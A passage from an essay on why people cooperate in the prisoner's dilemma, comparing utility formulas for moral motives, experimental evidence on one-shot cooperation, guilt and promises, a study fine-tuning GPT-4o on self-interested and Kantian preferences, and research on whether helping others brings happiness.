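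Alger and Weibull had a further reason for choosing this formula besides its resemblance to Kant's. They asked which preferences would survive if people with higher material payoffs became more common, and found that a mixture of selfishness and morality is stable even when nobody can see what anyone else wants. Their model allows people to meet others of their own type more often than they would by chance. Suppose that a share *s* of Ana's partners are like her and do whatever she does. Her average earnings are then 1 − *s* times what she earns with other people, plus *s* times what she earns when both players act as she does. This is the *homo moralis* formula with *s* in place of *k*. Someone whose *k* equals *s* therefore maximises her own average earnings, although she thinks she is following a moral rule.

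This could explain why some people have such preferences, but it gives Ana no material reason to act on them with Ben. When an experimenter pairs strangers at random, *s* is close to zero, and someone who cooperates because her *k* is above one half gives up money.

### How the motives compare

The table shows how strong each motive has to be for Ana to prefer cooperating. The last column names the game she and Ben are playing if both have the motive at a strength where each player's best action depends on what the other does.

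| Motive | To cooperate with a defector | To cooperate with a cooperator | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dollars only** | Never | Never | None: defection is dominant |
| **Fixed satisfaction *m*** | Above 1 | Above 4 | Chicken |
| **Satisfaction *m* only if the other cooperates** | Never | Above 4 | Assurance game |
| **Weight *a* on the other's money** | Above 1/9 | Above 4/9 | Chicken |
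| **Weight *w* that multiplies the payoff** | Above 0.667 | Above 0.625 | Assurance game |
| **Guilt weight *g*** | Never | Above 4/9 | Assurance game |
| **Weight *k* on everyone doing the same** | Above 1/5 | Above 1/2 | Chicken |

Knowing that Ana has a conscience is therefore not enough to predict what she will do. If Ben seems trustworthy, she may become more or less willing to cooperate, depending on her motive. The motives also respond differently to the stakes. If every payment doubles, the thresholds for a fixed satisfaction double too, but those for the weights do not. Experimenters can use these differences to find out which formulas fit what people do.

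### When payoffs depend on intentions

In all of these formulas, Ana's payoff depends on what she and Ben do, but not on why they do it. In 1993 the economist Matthew Rabin proposed a model of reciprocity in which payoffs also depend on intentions. As Fehr and Schmidt explain, Rabin's players judge an action by the intention behind it, and they want to be nice to people who treat them fairly and to punish people who hurt them.

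Suppose Ben cooperates. If he expected Ana to cooperate, he knowingly gave up $4 so that she would get $6 instead of $1. If he expected her to defect, he gave up $1 so that she would get $10 instead of $2. He was kind in either case. But if he misread the table and thought that cooperating paid him more, he was not being kind, and she has nothing to repay. How Ana feels about his cooperation therefore depends on what she thinks he believed, both about the payoffs and about what she would do.

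The same actions and the same dollars can therefore be worth different amounts to Ana, so we cannot write a single number in each cell of the table. Le Menestrel quotes Rabin's conclusion that it is "impossible" to capture these emotions by transforming the payoffs and then analysing the new game in the usual way. Le Menestrel offers his model as a way to transform the game, but it does not really answer Rabin, because the weight it puts on the act of cooperating stays the same whatever Ana thinks of Ben's motives.

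Reciprocity can make expectations of kindness or hostility self-fulfilling. If Ana and Ben each expect kindness and care enough about returning it, both cooperate. If each expects hostility, both defect. In this respect the game resembles an assurance game, but resentment as well as fear of losing money can keep the players from cooperating.

This realism makes the model harder to use. Rabin's version covers only games in which two players choose without seeing each other's moves. Fehr and Schmidt left intentions out of their model largely because they wanted to study markets and groups.

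### What the other player needs to know

Suppose some people get a satisfaction worth 6 from cooperating, but only if the other player cooperates too. They want to cooperate if they think the other player is more than one-third likely to do so. Suppose also that one person in five is like this, that everyone knows it, and that the rest care only about dollars. Ben is one of the conscientious people. He can't tell what Ana is like, so he thinks she is at most one-fifth likely to cooperate, and he defects.

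Now suppose Ana, who used to care only about dollars, becomes as conscientious as Ben. He does not know this, so his estimate stays the same and he still defects. She does not know what he is like either, so she also thinks the chance is at most one in five, and she still defects. They get $2 each, although both would have preferred to cooperate.

If Ana and Ben each knew that the other was conscientious, they could both cooperate, but cooperation still would not be certain. Ben might worry that Ana doubts him, and if he expects her to doubt him, he should defect. Beliefs about strangers in general also matter. If everyone knew that half of the population was conscientious, and expected conscientious people to cooperate, the chance of meeting someone who cooperates would be one in two. Every conscientious person would then have reason to cooperate without knowing anything about their partner.

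Ana would want to tell Ben that she has changed even if she still cared only about dollars, because she would get $10 instead of $2 if he believed her and cooperated. Her words are therefore evidence only if she finds them harder to say when they are false.

A private change of heart has more effect when it makes cooperation dominant, because Ana then cooperates whatever Ben believes about her. But in a game of chicken, being known to always cooperate can hurt her. If Ben gets a fixed satisfaction worth 2.5 from cooperating, he will cooperate if he thinks Ana will probably defect. Once he learns that she always cooperates, he does better by defecting, and she ends up with $1.

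Salahshour and Couzin built an evolutionary model in which players can see how altruistic the others are. The players maximise their altruistic utility, but they reproduce according to their material payoffs. In one set of simulations, a lone defector's payoff was 5, and cooperation evolved once the payoff from mutual cooperation exceeded 4, although selfish players would still all have defected. More altruistic players received more cooperation, because some players would cooperate only with altruists. A change in one player's values can change what her opponent does only if he knows about it, and Salahshour and Couzin call it crucial that players recognise each other's altruism.

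Even this would not help much with Ana and Ben's payments. To cooperate only with cooperators, an altruist would need a weight above 4/9 to cooperate with a cooperator and below 1/9 to defect against a defector, and no weight meets both conditions. If mutual cooperation paid $9.50 each, the first threshold would fall to 1/18, and people with weights between 1/18 and 1/9 would cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors.

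### Choosing whether to be moral

In the formulas so far, Ana's conscience is fixed before the game starts, and she only works out what it implies. Gouri Suresh and Studtmann (2025) object in *Angels and devils on our shoulders* that this doesn't let her decide whether to be moral. On some philosophical views, including Kant's, behaviour is moral only if the person chose it freely. They therefore let players choose a moral principle together with an action. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player can follow empathy or selfishness, or mix the two by choosing each with some probability.

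When both players mix in the same way, they cooperate more often if the stakes are high and less often if the temptation to defect is high. The model has no weight that the theorist can adjust to fit the data, which is an advantage over the formulas above. It could also explain why the same person cooperates one day and defects the next without supposing that her character has changed.

I doubt that this gives Ana the freedom that Gouri Suresh and Studtmann want for her. She chooses between empathy and selfishness by comparing the payoffs that each principle assigns to the outcomes, and the theorist has fixed these payoffs in advance. The model describes a person torn between two principles very well. But if a utility function fixed in advance takes away Ana's moral autonomy, a fixed function for comparing moralities would seem to take it away too.

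Another approach changes the definition of equilibrium, not the payoffs. In the economist John Roemer's Kantian equilibrium, roughly, nobody would prefer that all players change what they do in the same way. Mutual cooperation meets this condition because if both players switched to defecting, they would get $2 instead of $6. Roemer's approach resembles Sen's suggestion that people ask what "we" should do, and is open to the same objection.

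### Training language models on two of the formulas

Researchers can try to train a language model to act on a new utility function, which a person can't simply adopt. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o to maximise its own payoff and another to act as *homo moralis* with a *k* of one half. The February 2026 version of the paper compares both copies with GPT-4o without this training and with 112 people from an earlier experiment by Van Leeuwen and Alger.

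The main test was a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other sees the move before replying. Lu and colleagues used six sets of payoffs and ran each set 50 times. These are the average rates of cooperation:

| | Moving first | After the other cooperates | After the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 30% | 31% | 6% |
| **GPT-4o before this training** | 97% | 98% | 2% |
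| **Trained on self-interest** | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| **Trained on *homo moralis*** | 98% | 89% | 6% |

Before the training, GPT-4o cooperated far more than people did and hardly responded to changes in the payoffs. Raising the value of a point from 50 cents to $5,000 made no difference. The model also kept cooperating at high rates when instructed to be self-interested or to balance self-interest with Kantian morality. OpenAI's small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated, so language models have no single tendency in these games.

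Lu and colleagues also fitted a formula that combines envy, guilt and the Kantian weight. The guilt weight was 0.24 for people and 0.61 for the untrained GPT-4o, and the Kantian weight was 0.10 for people and 0.05 for GPT-4o. With the people's weights, a player in Ana's position would still face a prisoner's dilemma, since defecting against a cooperator would be worth about 7.0 and cooperating 6. With GPT-4o's weights, defecting would be worth only about 4.1, and two such players would be in an assurance game. Lu and colleagues warn that the weights summarise behaviour and do not reveal GPT-4o's true preferences. A fixed habit of cooperating could produce similar weights.

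Each copy was trained on 400 worked examples of this sequential game, each with different payoffs, step-by-step calculations and the best choice under the relevant formula. The copy trained on *homo moralis* seems to have learned more than a rule to cooperate. In the hardest set of payoffs, a lone defector got 90 points, a lone cooperator got 10, and mutual cooperation paid 45 each. After the other player had cooperated, this copy cooperated only 32% of the time, compared with 100% in the other five sets. That fits the formula, because players who were equally likely to be the lone defector or the lone cooperator would average 50 points, more than the 45 from mutual cooperation. A Kantian who cares about points would therefore not want everyone to cooperate in that game.

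The copy trained on self-interest always cooperated when it moved first, although its own stated beliefs implied that defecting would earn more. In the hardest set of payoffs, it estimated a 50% chance that the other player would cooperate if it cooperated, and a 47% chance if it defected. Cooperating would then earn 27.5 points on average, and defecting about 50. Lu and colleagues suggest that their training examples included too many games in which cooperating first earns more. Taken as evidence of preferences, these choices would imply that the copy gave weight to something besides its own payoff. Its fitted Kantian weight was 0.17, although its training examples assumed a weight of zero.

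*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that language models' behavior in games may not directly express their preferences, and estimates preferences and decision-making tendencies together, using three social dilemmas and 15 other tests. Lehtinen raised the same problem about people.

Lu and colleagues then tested the trained copies outside these games. When asked whether a self-driving car should sacrifice its passenger to save ten pedestrians, both copies and the untrained model always answered yes. Lu and colleagues acknowledge in their January 2026 version that this result can't show that the training produced different preferences. But when a family member was on board, the copy trained on self-interest became less willing to buy a car that would sacrifice its passengers, while the copy trained on *homo moralis* did not.

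The models also set prices as two competing sellers. When the instructions encouraged competition, the copy trained on self-interest charged the competitive price, and the copy trained on *homo moralis* charged well below it. When the instructions hinted at collusion, the *homo moralis* copy raised its prices the least. Its low prices would be good for customers, but they do not follow from the formula, which gives no weight to customers. A seller who asks what she would earn if her competitor charged the same price should want both of them to charge the monopoly price. This copy was therefore not behaving like *homo moralis* in this market, though the training may have taught it to behave in a way that people would call moral.

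## Experiments on why people cooperate once with strangers

If people cared only about their own money, nobody would cooperate in an anonymous one-shot prisoner's dilemma, however much mutual cooperation paid. *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, 2016) reports a test of this with 348 people at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Each person was paired with an unknown partner in the same room, chose once whether to cooperate or defect, and took home the money. If only one of them cooperated, the cooperator got $1 and the defector $7. If both defected, they got $2 each. If both cooperated, they got $3, $4, $5 or $6 each, depending on the session.

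After choosing, the players guessed what share of the room had cooperated, and they earned $3 if they were within five percentage points. Another 199 people read the rules and guessed without playing.

| Payment for mutual cooperation | Share who cooperated | Cooperators' average guess | Defectors' average guess | Non-players' average guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **$3** | 23% | 47% | 28% | 46% |
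| **$4** | 34% | 59% | 35% | 53% |
| **$5** | 51% | 65% | 30% | 56% |
| **$6** | 60% | 68% | 43% | 63% |

In the $6 game, defecting always earns exactly $1 more and costs the partner $5, whatever the partner does. So anyone who gets a fixed satisfaction worth more than $1 from cooperating should cooperate whatever they expect the partner to do, and so should an altruist who values a dollar for the partner at more than 20 cents of their own. Yet the cooperators expected far more cooperation than the defectors did. Perhaps many people want to cooperate only with other cooperators, or perhaps people who have just cooperated assume that others are like them. Charness and colleagues think beliefs and choices probably affect each other.

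### Which payments matter

Raising the payment for mutual cooperation increases its advantage over mutual defection, but also reduces the gain from exploiting a cooperator. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) used eight games to separate these effects in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*. Mutual cooperation always paid each player 500 points, and mutual defection paid 200 or 400. A lone defector got 600 or 800, and a lone cooperator got between 20 and 180.

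When 1,609 online workers each played one of these games, between 47% and 64% cooperated. Cooperation was about 7 percentage points higher when mutual defection paid 200 instead of 400. Neither the temptation to exploit a cooperator nor the risk of being the lone cooperator made a clear difference. In another study, 273 students and online workers each played all eight games, and the larger temptation lowered cooperation by about 9 points among the students and 11 among the workers. People seem to respond to the temptation only when they can compare games.

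The finding that risk made no difference is hard to reconcile with the formulas that describe Ana's motives. In all of them, a lower payment for a lone cooperator makes cooperating less attractive, unless she is sure that Ben will cooperate. Friederike Mengel had found a strong effect of risk when she pooled 73 games from earlier research. But when Gächter and colleagues kept only the 36 that were strict prisoner's dilemmas and in which mutual cooperation gave the largest combined payment, the effect was no longer significant.

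Some people may not have thought much about the payments. In the study where each person played one game, people's guesses about what their partner would do depended mainly on which action was labeled "A". Most apparently expected their partner to choose A, whatever it paid.

### A larger total or an equal split

Raising the payment for mutual cooperation from $3 to $6 each increases the total and helps the worse-off player, while keeping the split equal. Cooperators could care about any of these. Schneider and Shields (2022), in *Motives for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, tried to distinguish these motives with 150 students at a private university in California. In one game, mutual cooperation paid each player $4. In another, it paid one player $4 and the other $6. All other payments were the same in both games.

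People who want a larger total should cooperate more in the unequal game, even if they are the one who gets $4. People who care about whoever is worse off should cooperate equally often in both games, because the lower payment is $4 in each. Only people who dislike inequality should cooperate less in the unequal game. Of the students who stood to get $4, 37% cooperated in the equal game and 24% in the unequal one. Students who stood to get $6 also cooperated less in the unequal game (36%) than when both players would get $6 (51%). Schneider and Shields conclude that dislike of inequality is the main motive.

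Another of their results makes this doubtful. They asked the students what they would do if their partner had already cooperated. Among those due to get $4, 35% would cooperate in the unequal game and 37% in the equal one, which is not a significant difference. Those due to get $6 would cooperate 57% of the time in both games. The split is just as unequal when one player moves first, so a dislike of inequality should have shown up here too. Schneider and Shields also mention that an equal split may be a focal point, an obvious outcome for two strangers to aim at when neither can see what the other is doing. The focal point explanation seems to fit the pattern better.

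### Six formulas for the same choices

Someone who already knows that her partner has cooperated doesn't have to guess what the partner will do, so her choice is better evidence of what she wants. *Revealed Preferences in a Sequential Prisoners' Dilemma* (Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which 96 students in Zürich played a game of this kind. The payments were in the same proportions as Ana and Ben's, and the largest was 15 Swiss francs, then about $9. Each student decided what to do when moving first, and how to reply to cooperation and to defection. A die then determined which decisions counted.

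| Replies | Students | Share who cooperated when moving first |
|---|---|---|
| **Always defect** | 45 | 29% |
| **Repay cooperation, defect after defection** | 36 | 92% |
| **Always cooperate** | 9 | 78% |
| **Do the opposite of the partner** | 6 | 17% |

Nearly half of the students would therefore have repaid cooperation, although exploiting it was safe and paid two thirds more.

Miettinen and colleagues then compared six utility functions, using each student's own guesses about how others would reply. The six were self-interest, altruism, dislike of inequality, *homo moralis*, a concern for the total that weakens when one falls behind, and a version of that concern in which people also turn against a partner who defects. Because a flexible function can fit almost anyone, they also scored each function by taking the share of students it fitted and subtracting the share of possible answers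 it would have fitted. A function that allowed every answer would score zero.

| Formula | Share of students it fits | Score |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-interest** | 28% | 0.16 |
| **Altruism** | 44% | 0.02 |
| **Dislike of inequality** | 60% | 0.28 |
| **Conditional concern for the total** | 82% | 0.26 |
| **The same with reciprocity** | 83% | 0.26 |
| ***Homo moralis*** | 83% | 0.33 |

The shares come from an analysis that let eight groups of students have different weights, and the scores come from a stricter analysis with four groups. *Homo moralis* has the best score, but the ranking depends on the method. When Miettinen and colleagues treated all the students as alike apart from random variation, dislike of inequality did best on the standard measures, and *homo moralis* did no better than self-interest. With four groups and random variation, the two formulas based on a conditional concern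 for the total did best.

Altruism fits the students' choices poorly throughout, because an altruist generous enough to repay cooperation at these payments would also cooperate with a defector, and few students did that. None of the other formulas clearly fits best. A student who repays cooperation might be returning a kindness, might dislike coming out ahead, or might be following a rule she would want everyone to follow. At these payments, all three motives lead to the same reply.

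### Whether generous people are consistent

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, asked whether unselfish people have stable preferences. Their 176 economics students divided tokens between themselves and an anonymous stranger, who had no say. Each student made at least eight such decisions, knowing that one, picked at random, would count. The price of giving varied, so that in one decision a token was worth three points to the student and one to the stranger, and in another the reverse. Each point was worth 10 cents.

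GARP is the generalised axiom of revealed preference. If Ana picks outcome A when she could have had B, she reveals that she likes A at least as much as B. If she also picks B when she could have had C, she reveals that she likes A at least as much as C, and so on along the chain. Her choices violate the axiom if she picks the outcome at the end of a chain when she could have had the one at the start with tokens to spare.

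Suppose Ana has 60 tokens, each worth 20 cents to her or 10 cents to Ben. She keeps 10 and passes 50, so she gets $2 and he gets $5. Then the values switch, which makes giving cheaper, but she keeps 50 and passes 10, so she gets $5 and he gets $2. Each time, she could have produced the other outcome with only 45 of her 60 tokens. Her choices therefore imply that she strictly prefers each outcome to the other, and no sensible utility function can fit both choices.

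Of the 176 students, 158 never broke the rules of consistency. Most of the remaining 18 would have passed if one of their choices had been very slightly different, and only three broke the rules seriously. The test was demanding, since 78% of simulated people who chose at random failed it with eight decisions, and 95% failed with the eleven decisions that some of the students faced.

The students also gave more when the tokens were worth more to the stranger. With 40 tokens worth four times as much to the stranger as to them, they passed about 15 on average, but only 3 when the values were reversed. In *Giving according to GARP*, a retrospective on the study, Eckel (2021) compares this to how shoppers respond to prices and income. The students' preferences varied a lot, however. About 23% kept everything, 14% always equalised the payments, and 6% gave the tokens to whoever they were worth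 more to. The rest came close to one of these patterns.

So people's desire to be generous can be as consistent as their desire for cherries. But the perfectly selfish students passed the test too, and it does not show why the others gave. Ana's game is also difficult because she has to guess what someone else will do, which the students did not have to do.

### Not wanting to know

Andreoni and Miller's students always knew how their choices affected the stranger. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Kuang, Dana and Weber (2007) let people avoid knowing this. One person chose between two options that affected both their own payment and a stranger's. In some versions, the chooser could leave themselves or the stranger uncertain about how the choice had led to the outcome. People were significantly less generous in these versions.

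Suppose Ana can take $6, which leaves Ben with $1, or $5, which gives Ben $5 too. She takes the $5, giving up $1 so that he gets $4 more. In a second version, a coin toss may have swapped Ben's two payments, and Ana can click a button to find out for free. If she clicks and then makes sure that Ben gets $5, she earns $5.50 on average. If she takes the $6 without clicking, she gets 50 cents more, but Ben gets only $3 on average. Clicking and then helping Ben therefore costs her 50 cents and brings him $2, the same rate she accepted in the first version. If she was generous because she wanted Ben to have the money, she should click.

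Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, repeated the experiment with a double-blind procedure and controls for other explanations. They confirmed that many people chose to ignore the consequences when they could do so at the click of a button, and that fair behaviour then became less common. A wish to impress the experimenter is therefore unlikely to be the full explanation.

The people whose behaviour changed seem to have wanted not to be knowingly unfair, which is different from wanting the stranger to do well. Staying ignorant kept their conscience quiet while they took the money, roughly as the pill would have done for Ana. The experiment is no evidence against people who would have been fair in either version. But it probably understates how easy it is to stay ignorant in ordinary life because, as *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* points out, people keep up biased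 beliefs much more easily when all their peers share them.

### Promises and guilt

Guilt can also make people more cooperative. In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) let people send each other messages in a game of trust and recorded their promises, lies and beliefs. Promises were associated with more trustworthy behaviour. The evidence fitted guilt aversion, the theory that people try to live up to others' expectations to avoid feeling guilty about letting them down.

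In Ana's game the theory might work as follows. Ben has cooperated, and he thought she would do the same with probability *b*, so he expects 1 + 5*b* dollars. If she defects he gets $1, which is 5*b* dollars less than he expected. Suppose her guilt is as bad for her as losing that amount herself. If she thinks *b* is 0.4, her guilt is equivalent to losing $2, and defecting gains her $4, so she defects. A promise to cooperate can change her choice by raising what she thinks he expects. If she now thinks *b* is 0.9, her guilt from defecting would be equivalent to losing $4.50, so she keeps her word.

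Alternatively, people may simply hate to break their word, whatever the other person expects. Charness and Dufwenberg (2008), in *Broken Promises*, tested this by replacing free messages with a ready-made promise that players could choose whether to send. Players then behaved much as they did when they could not communicate. If they simply hated breaking their word, the ready-made promise should have worked too. The results mainly supported guilt aversion, with some support for another motive. Ederer and Stremitzer (2017) list several other experiments in which promises considerably raised cooperation, even when the promises were not binding.

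People's beliefs about what others expect of them may result from what they already intend to do. Someone who means to keep her promise may assume that the other person is counting on her. Miettinen and colleagues found a similar tendency among the students in Zürich, estimating that their guesses about others' behavior gave a weight of 0.53 to how others really behaved and 0.27 to how they would behave themselves. This makes a link between expectations and cooperation weaker evidence that people cooperate out of guilt.

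### Experience and higher stakes

Binmore accepts that somewhat more than half of people cooperate the first time they play a prisoner's dilemma, but he denies that this shows much about their preferences. If the game is simple, the money is adequate and people have plenty of time to learn by trial and error, he expects most of them to end up playing much as self-interested players would.

His best evidence comes from public goods games, in which each member of a group can pay into a common fund that benefits everyone. He cites surveys by John Ledyard and David Sally, who both found that 90% of players end up contributing nothing. He also gives an example of beginners applying an everyday norm. When the anthropologist Jean Ensminger described a public goods game to her assistants among the Orma, an East African people, they immediately recognised it as "harambee", the village collections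 that pay for projects such as schools. Players who shirked in the experiment faced no punishment, unlike villagers who shirk a real collection.

The decline in contributions has at least one other explanation. Someone who wants to cooperate only with cooperators will also stop once she learns how many people defect, even though her preferences may not have changed. In Zürich, a student who repaid cooperation would have met an unconditional defector nearly half the time.

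A result from Gächter and colleagues is harder to explain this way. Cooperation tended to fall as people worked through the eight games, although they didn't learn what their partners had done until the end. Simply thinking about such games for longer may make people less cooperative, which supports Binmore.

Other experiments seem to count against Binmore. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter let players in a public goods game pay to punish those who contributed little. Players learned to cooperate over about ten rounds, even though it cost money to punish someone they would never meet again. Binmore replies that this takes only a little anger, because many people can share the small cost of punishing the worst offender. His reply is reasonable, but in making it he concedes that a feeling with no material payoff can sustain cooperation among experienced players. In a simulated labour market, workers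 rewarded generous employers with extra effort, which also suggests a lasting taste for returning favours. Binmore points out that workers made the least effort possible in 16 of the 26 final rounds in which they could return a favour. But in the other ten they returned it, even though they had nothing left to gain.

There is less evidence about stakes. Schneider and Shields multiplied every payment by five in one game, so that mutual cooperation paid each player $20 and a lone defector got $35. Cooperation fell from 36% to 30%. The students had expected it to rise, with their average guess about others' cooperation going from about 55% to 61%. If people cooperated to get a fixed amount of satisfaction, we might expect a much larger fall, because cooperating with a cooperator now cost $15 instead of $3.

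However, the test is weaker than it looks. Only one of the games would count, and the large simultaneous game had a one-in-twelve chance of being chosen, so a possible $15 loss was an expected loss of only $1.25. Someone who felt good just from choosing to cooperate could have had that feeling at this small expected cost. Gächter and colleagues mention earlier public goods and trust experiments that suggest similar behaviour at higher stakes, but those were not prisoner's dilemmas.

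Binmore is right that a person's first choice in an unfamiliar game is poor evidence of a lasting preference. The evidence that higher stakes would end cooperation is much weaker. He grants that most people will often make small sacrifices for strangers, and that a few will sometimes make large ones. So at the stakes in Ana's game, he does not dispute that many people care about more than their own money.

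### Consistent choices and good reasons

The most informative of these experiments changed something besides the payments, because different motives can lead to the same choices when only the payments change. Changing what people can know about the harm they do, or what others expect of them, can distinguish a wish to help from a wish to avoid guilt. But these experiments compare groups, and they seldom show why any one person cooperated.

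It is harder still to show that the cooperators were rational. Andreoni and Miller write that consistent altruism "meets our definition of rationality", and by that definition nearly all of their students were rational. But people can have consistent preferences without good reasons for them. A student who gave money away only because she thought it would bring her luck could have passed the same test.

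Finding that clever people cooperate more would not help much either, since Hume's sensible knave is clever too. Among people with similar guesses about what others would do, Charness and colleagues found that an extra 100 points on the SAT, an American university entrance test, was associated with 2.7 percentage points more cooperation. But Schneider and Shields found no significant link between cooperation and scores on a test of whether people resist tempting wrong answers.

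Sen's looser standard, that a choice is rational if the person would not reject it after reflection, is easier to test. An experimenter could explain the arguments for defecting and for cooperating, show players how each choice would affect their partner, and let them choose again. Cooperators who stuck to their choice would meet Sen's standard. To decide whether they had a good reason, we would still have to judge the arguments that persuaded them.

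## Whether acting rightly makes people better off

Cooperating with Ben costs Ana between $1 and $4. Hume thought honest people valued their peace of mind more than any dishonest profit, but he could only appeal to his readers' experience. Psychologists have since tested a related claim, that helping others makes people happier, by randomly assigning some people to help and others not to.

Proulx, Castaneto and colleagues (2025), in *A narrative review of the consistency, rigor and generalizability of experiments*, counted 71 experiments on whether helping others makes people happier. Two meta-analyses, which combine results from many studies, found that helping made people slightly happier, but most of the underlying studies had too few participants to measure such a small effect reliably. Researchers preregistered only 19 of the 71 experiments, meaning they recorded in advance what they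 would test and how. About half of those 19 had enough participants, and in these, happiness rose most consistently when people spent money on others. Experiments outside rich Western countries had mixed results, and most were small.

### Spending money on oneself or on others

Much of this research goes back to a 2008 experiment with only 46 people. Elizabeth Dunn, Lara Aknin and Michael Norton gave each of them $5 or $20 to spend that day on themselves or on someone else. By evening, those who had spent it on someone else were happier by roughly half a standard deviation, a measure of how much people typically differ from the average. The amount they received made no detectable difference.

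Kim, Adams and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Prosocial spending encourages happiness* with 133 students at Berkeley, who got $10 each. On the original measure, those who spent the money on someone else were no happier than the others. That measure is mostly about how alert, strong, determined or enthusiastic people feel, so it could miss quiet satisfaction. Kim and colleagues also asked the students how happy they had been immediately after spending the money. Those who had spent it on someone else averaged 4.36 out of 5 and the others 4.04, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. This analysis was exploratory, however, and some students may have said that giving made them happy because they thought it should have.

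Aknin, Dunn and colleagues ran much larger tests of their own finding in *Does spending money on others promote happiness?* (2020). In the first, 712 students bought something either for themselves or for a stranger in need. As Kim and colleagues explain, both groups bought goody bags with identical contents, and the strangers were sick children whom the students did not meet. Students who bought for a child were happier by about 0.3 standard deviations. In the second test, 1,950 adults recalled spending money on themselves or on someone else, and those who recalled spending it on someone else were no happier. The third test repeated the second with 5,199 people and some changes to make them engage more with the task. This time, those who recalled spending on someone else were slightly happier.

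Even the effect of 0.3 in the first test is modest. If we picked one student at random from each group, the one who had bought for a child would be the happier of the two about 58% of the time.

*The Emotional Rewards of Prosocial Spending Are Robust and Replicable*, which covers 15 preregistered experiments, calls the evidence somewhat mixed but concludes that the emotional benefit is reliable in large samples. It also finds that choice and visible impact matter. Ana has both, because she decides for herself and can see from the payoff table exactly how much Ben gains. She will never meet him, but that may not matter much, because Aknin et al. (2013) found the effect in Canada and South Africa even when people buying items for charity had no chance to build social ties.

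The students who bought for a child went without the treat themselves. If they still ended up happier, their satisfaction more than made up for the loss, at least for the moment. We want to know whether the same would be true of Ana. But the students who bought for themselves had done nothing wrong, whereas Ana would be exploiting Ben if she defected while he cooperated. The experiments therefore don't measure any guilt she would avoid by cooperating. They also test kindness, but Ana may cooperate because it is fair or because she gave her word, which may be less enjoyable than giving a present to a sick child.

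### What toddlers enjoy about giving

Children seem to enjoy giving before they are likely to have any idea of duty. Tan, Van de Vondervoort and colleagues (2026), in *Toddlers Are Happier Giving to Others Than to Themselves*, tested 134 children aged 16 to 24 months. Each child got eight treats and met a puppet that said "yum" and pretended to eat whatever it received. Observers who saw only the children's faces rated their happiness from 1 to 7 in several situations.

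| What happened | Average happiness |
|---|---|
| **The child gave Monkey one of their own treats** | 5.07 |
| **The child gave Monkey a treat from the experimenter** | 5.16 |
| **The child watched the experimenter give Monkey a treat** | 4.94 |
| **The child gave themselves a treat from the experimenter** | 4.21 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that the children enjoyed giving because it benefited someone else, not because they liked following instructions. They seem right about the instructions, since the children were not especially happy when told to give themselves a treat. But most of the difference appeared even when the children only watched. They were 0.73 points happier when they saw Monkey get a treat than when they gave themselves one. Giving Monkey the experimenter's treat made them another 0.22 points happier than watching did. Giving Monkey their own treat made them 0.13 points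 happier than watching, a difference too small to rule out chance. The children may have been pleased for Monkey, or may simply have liked watching a puppet eat.

If adults are similar, much of Ana's good feeling could be pleasure that Ben did well, which she would feel even if someone else had paid him. The toddlers also looked no happier after giving up something of their own than after giving away something that was no loss to them.

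### Whether the feeling lasts

Armin Falk and Thomas Graeber tested much higher stakes in *Delayed negative effects of prosocial spending on happiness* (2020). Each participant either received €100 or triggered a €350 donation for medical treatment, enough to save one life on average. Participants chose between two lotteries, one with a better chance of saving a life and the other with a better chance of the money. Shortly afterwards, those who had saved a life were slightly happier than those who had got the money, but a month later they were less happy. This was true even among people who had chosen the lottery with the better chance of saving a life.

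This is the best evidence that the pleasure of doing good fades faster than the benefit of a substantial sum, but it is weaker evidence about a clear conscience. Someone who chose the better chance of saving a life and got the money had acted just as well as someone who made the same choice and saved a life. The first person could have both a clear conscience and the €100, but Ana cannot. We could try to isolate the value of a clear conscience by comparing people who chose different lotteries, but those people probably differed to begin with.

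Those who chose the better chance of saving a life may have wrongly expected it to make them happier. Or they may have cared more about saving a life than about how they would feel in a month, in which case they are a real example of what Sen called commitment.

Repeating kind acts does not clearly produce a lasting gain either. *Using prosocial behavior to safeguard mental health and foster emotional well-being* describes a trial of 1,234 people during the COVID-19 pandemic that compared kind acts with neutral acts and with treats for oneself. The planned comparisons showed no significant benefit from kind acts. Exploratory analyses that took more account of whether people had followed the instructions linked kind acts to slightly less anxiety and a slightly stronger sense that one's life is valuable, and these effects persisted at follow-up.

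Giving blood takes time and involves some discomfort, so it is closer to a sacrifice than buying a small gift is. Ou-Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Blood donation and subjective wellbeing*, surveyed 601 donors in Guangzhou, China. The donors reported higher well-being than people who had never given blood, but so did non-donors whom the researchers had just asked to remember a kind act. After the donors' blood had reached a hospital, half of them received a message that it had saved lives. The message strengthened their sense of being capable, free and close to others, but it had no direct effect on their well-being.

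### Reward in the brain

Brain scans provide evidence that doesn't rely on people's own reports, which may reflect what they think they should feel. In 2002, James Rilling and colleagues scanned 36 women while they played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When both players cooperated, activity increased in several areas that also respond to rewards such as money, including the nucleus accumbens and the caudate nucleus. Rilling and colleagues proposed that this response helps people resist the temptation to exploit a cooperator. But a player who cared only about money might show the same response, because a partner who has just cooperated may well do so again, which would increase the player's future earnings.

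William Harbaugh, Ulrich Mayr and Daniel Burghart (2007) used donations to a food bank instead, so participants could not get the money back. They gave 19 women $100 each and scanned their brains as some of it went to the food bank, sometimes by the women's own choice and sometimes compulsorily, like a tax. Brain areas linked to reward responded even to the compulsory transfers, which suggests that the women were glad that the food bank got the money. The response was stronger when they gave voluntarily, as we would expect if giving also produces a warm glow, though they may just have liked having a choice.

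Neither study shows directly that anyone felt pleasure. The nucleus accumbens is also active when people expect a reward, want something or are surprised by good news, and people with addictions can badly want a drug they no longer enjoy. Even if Ana feels pleasure, a scan that ends within hours cannot show whether she will still be glad next week. For the reason Butler gave, it also cannot show that she cooperated for the sake of the pleasure.

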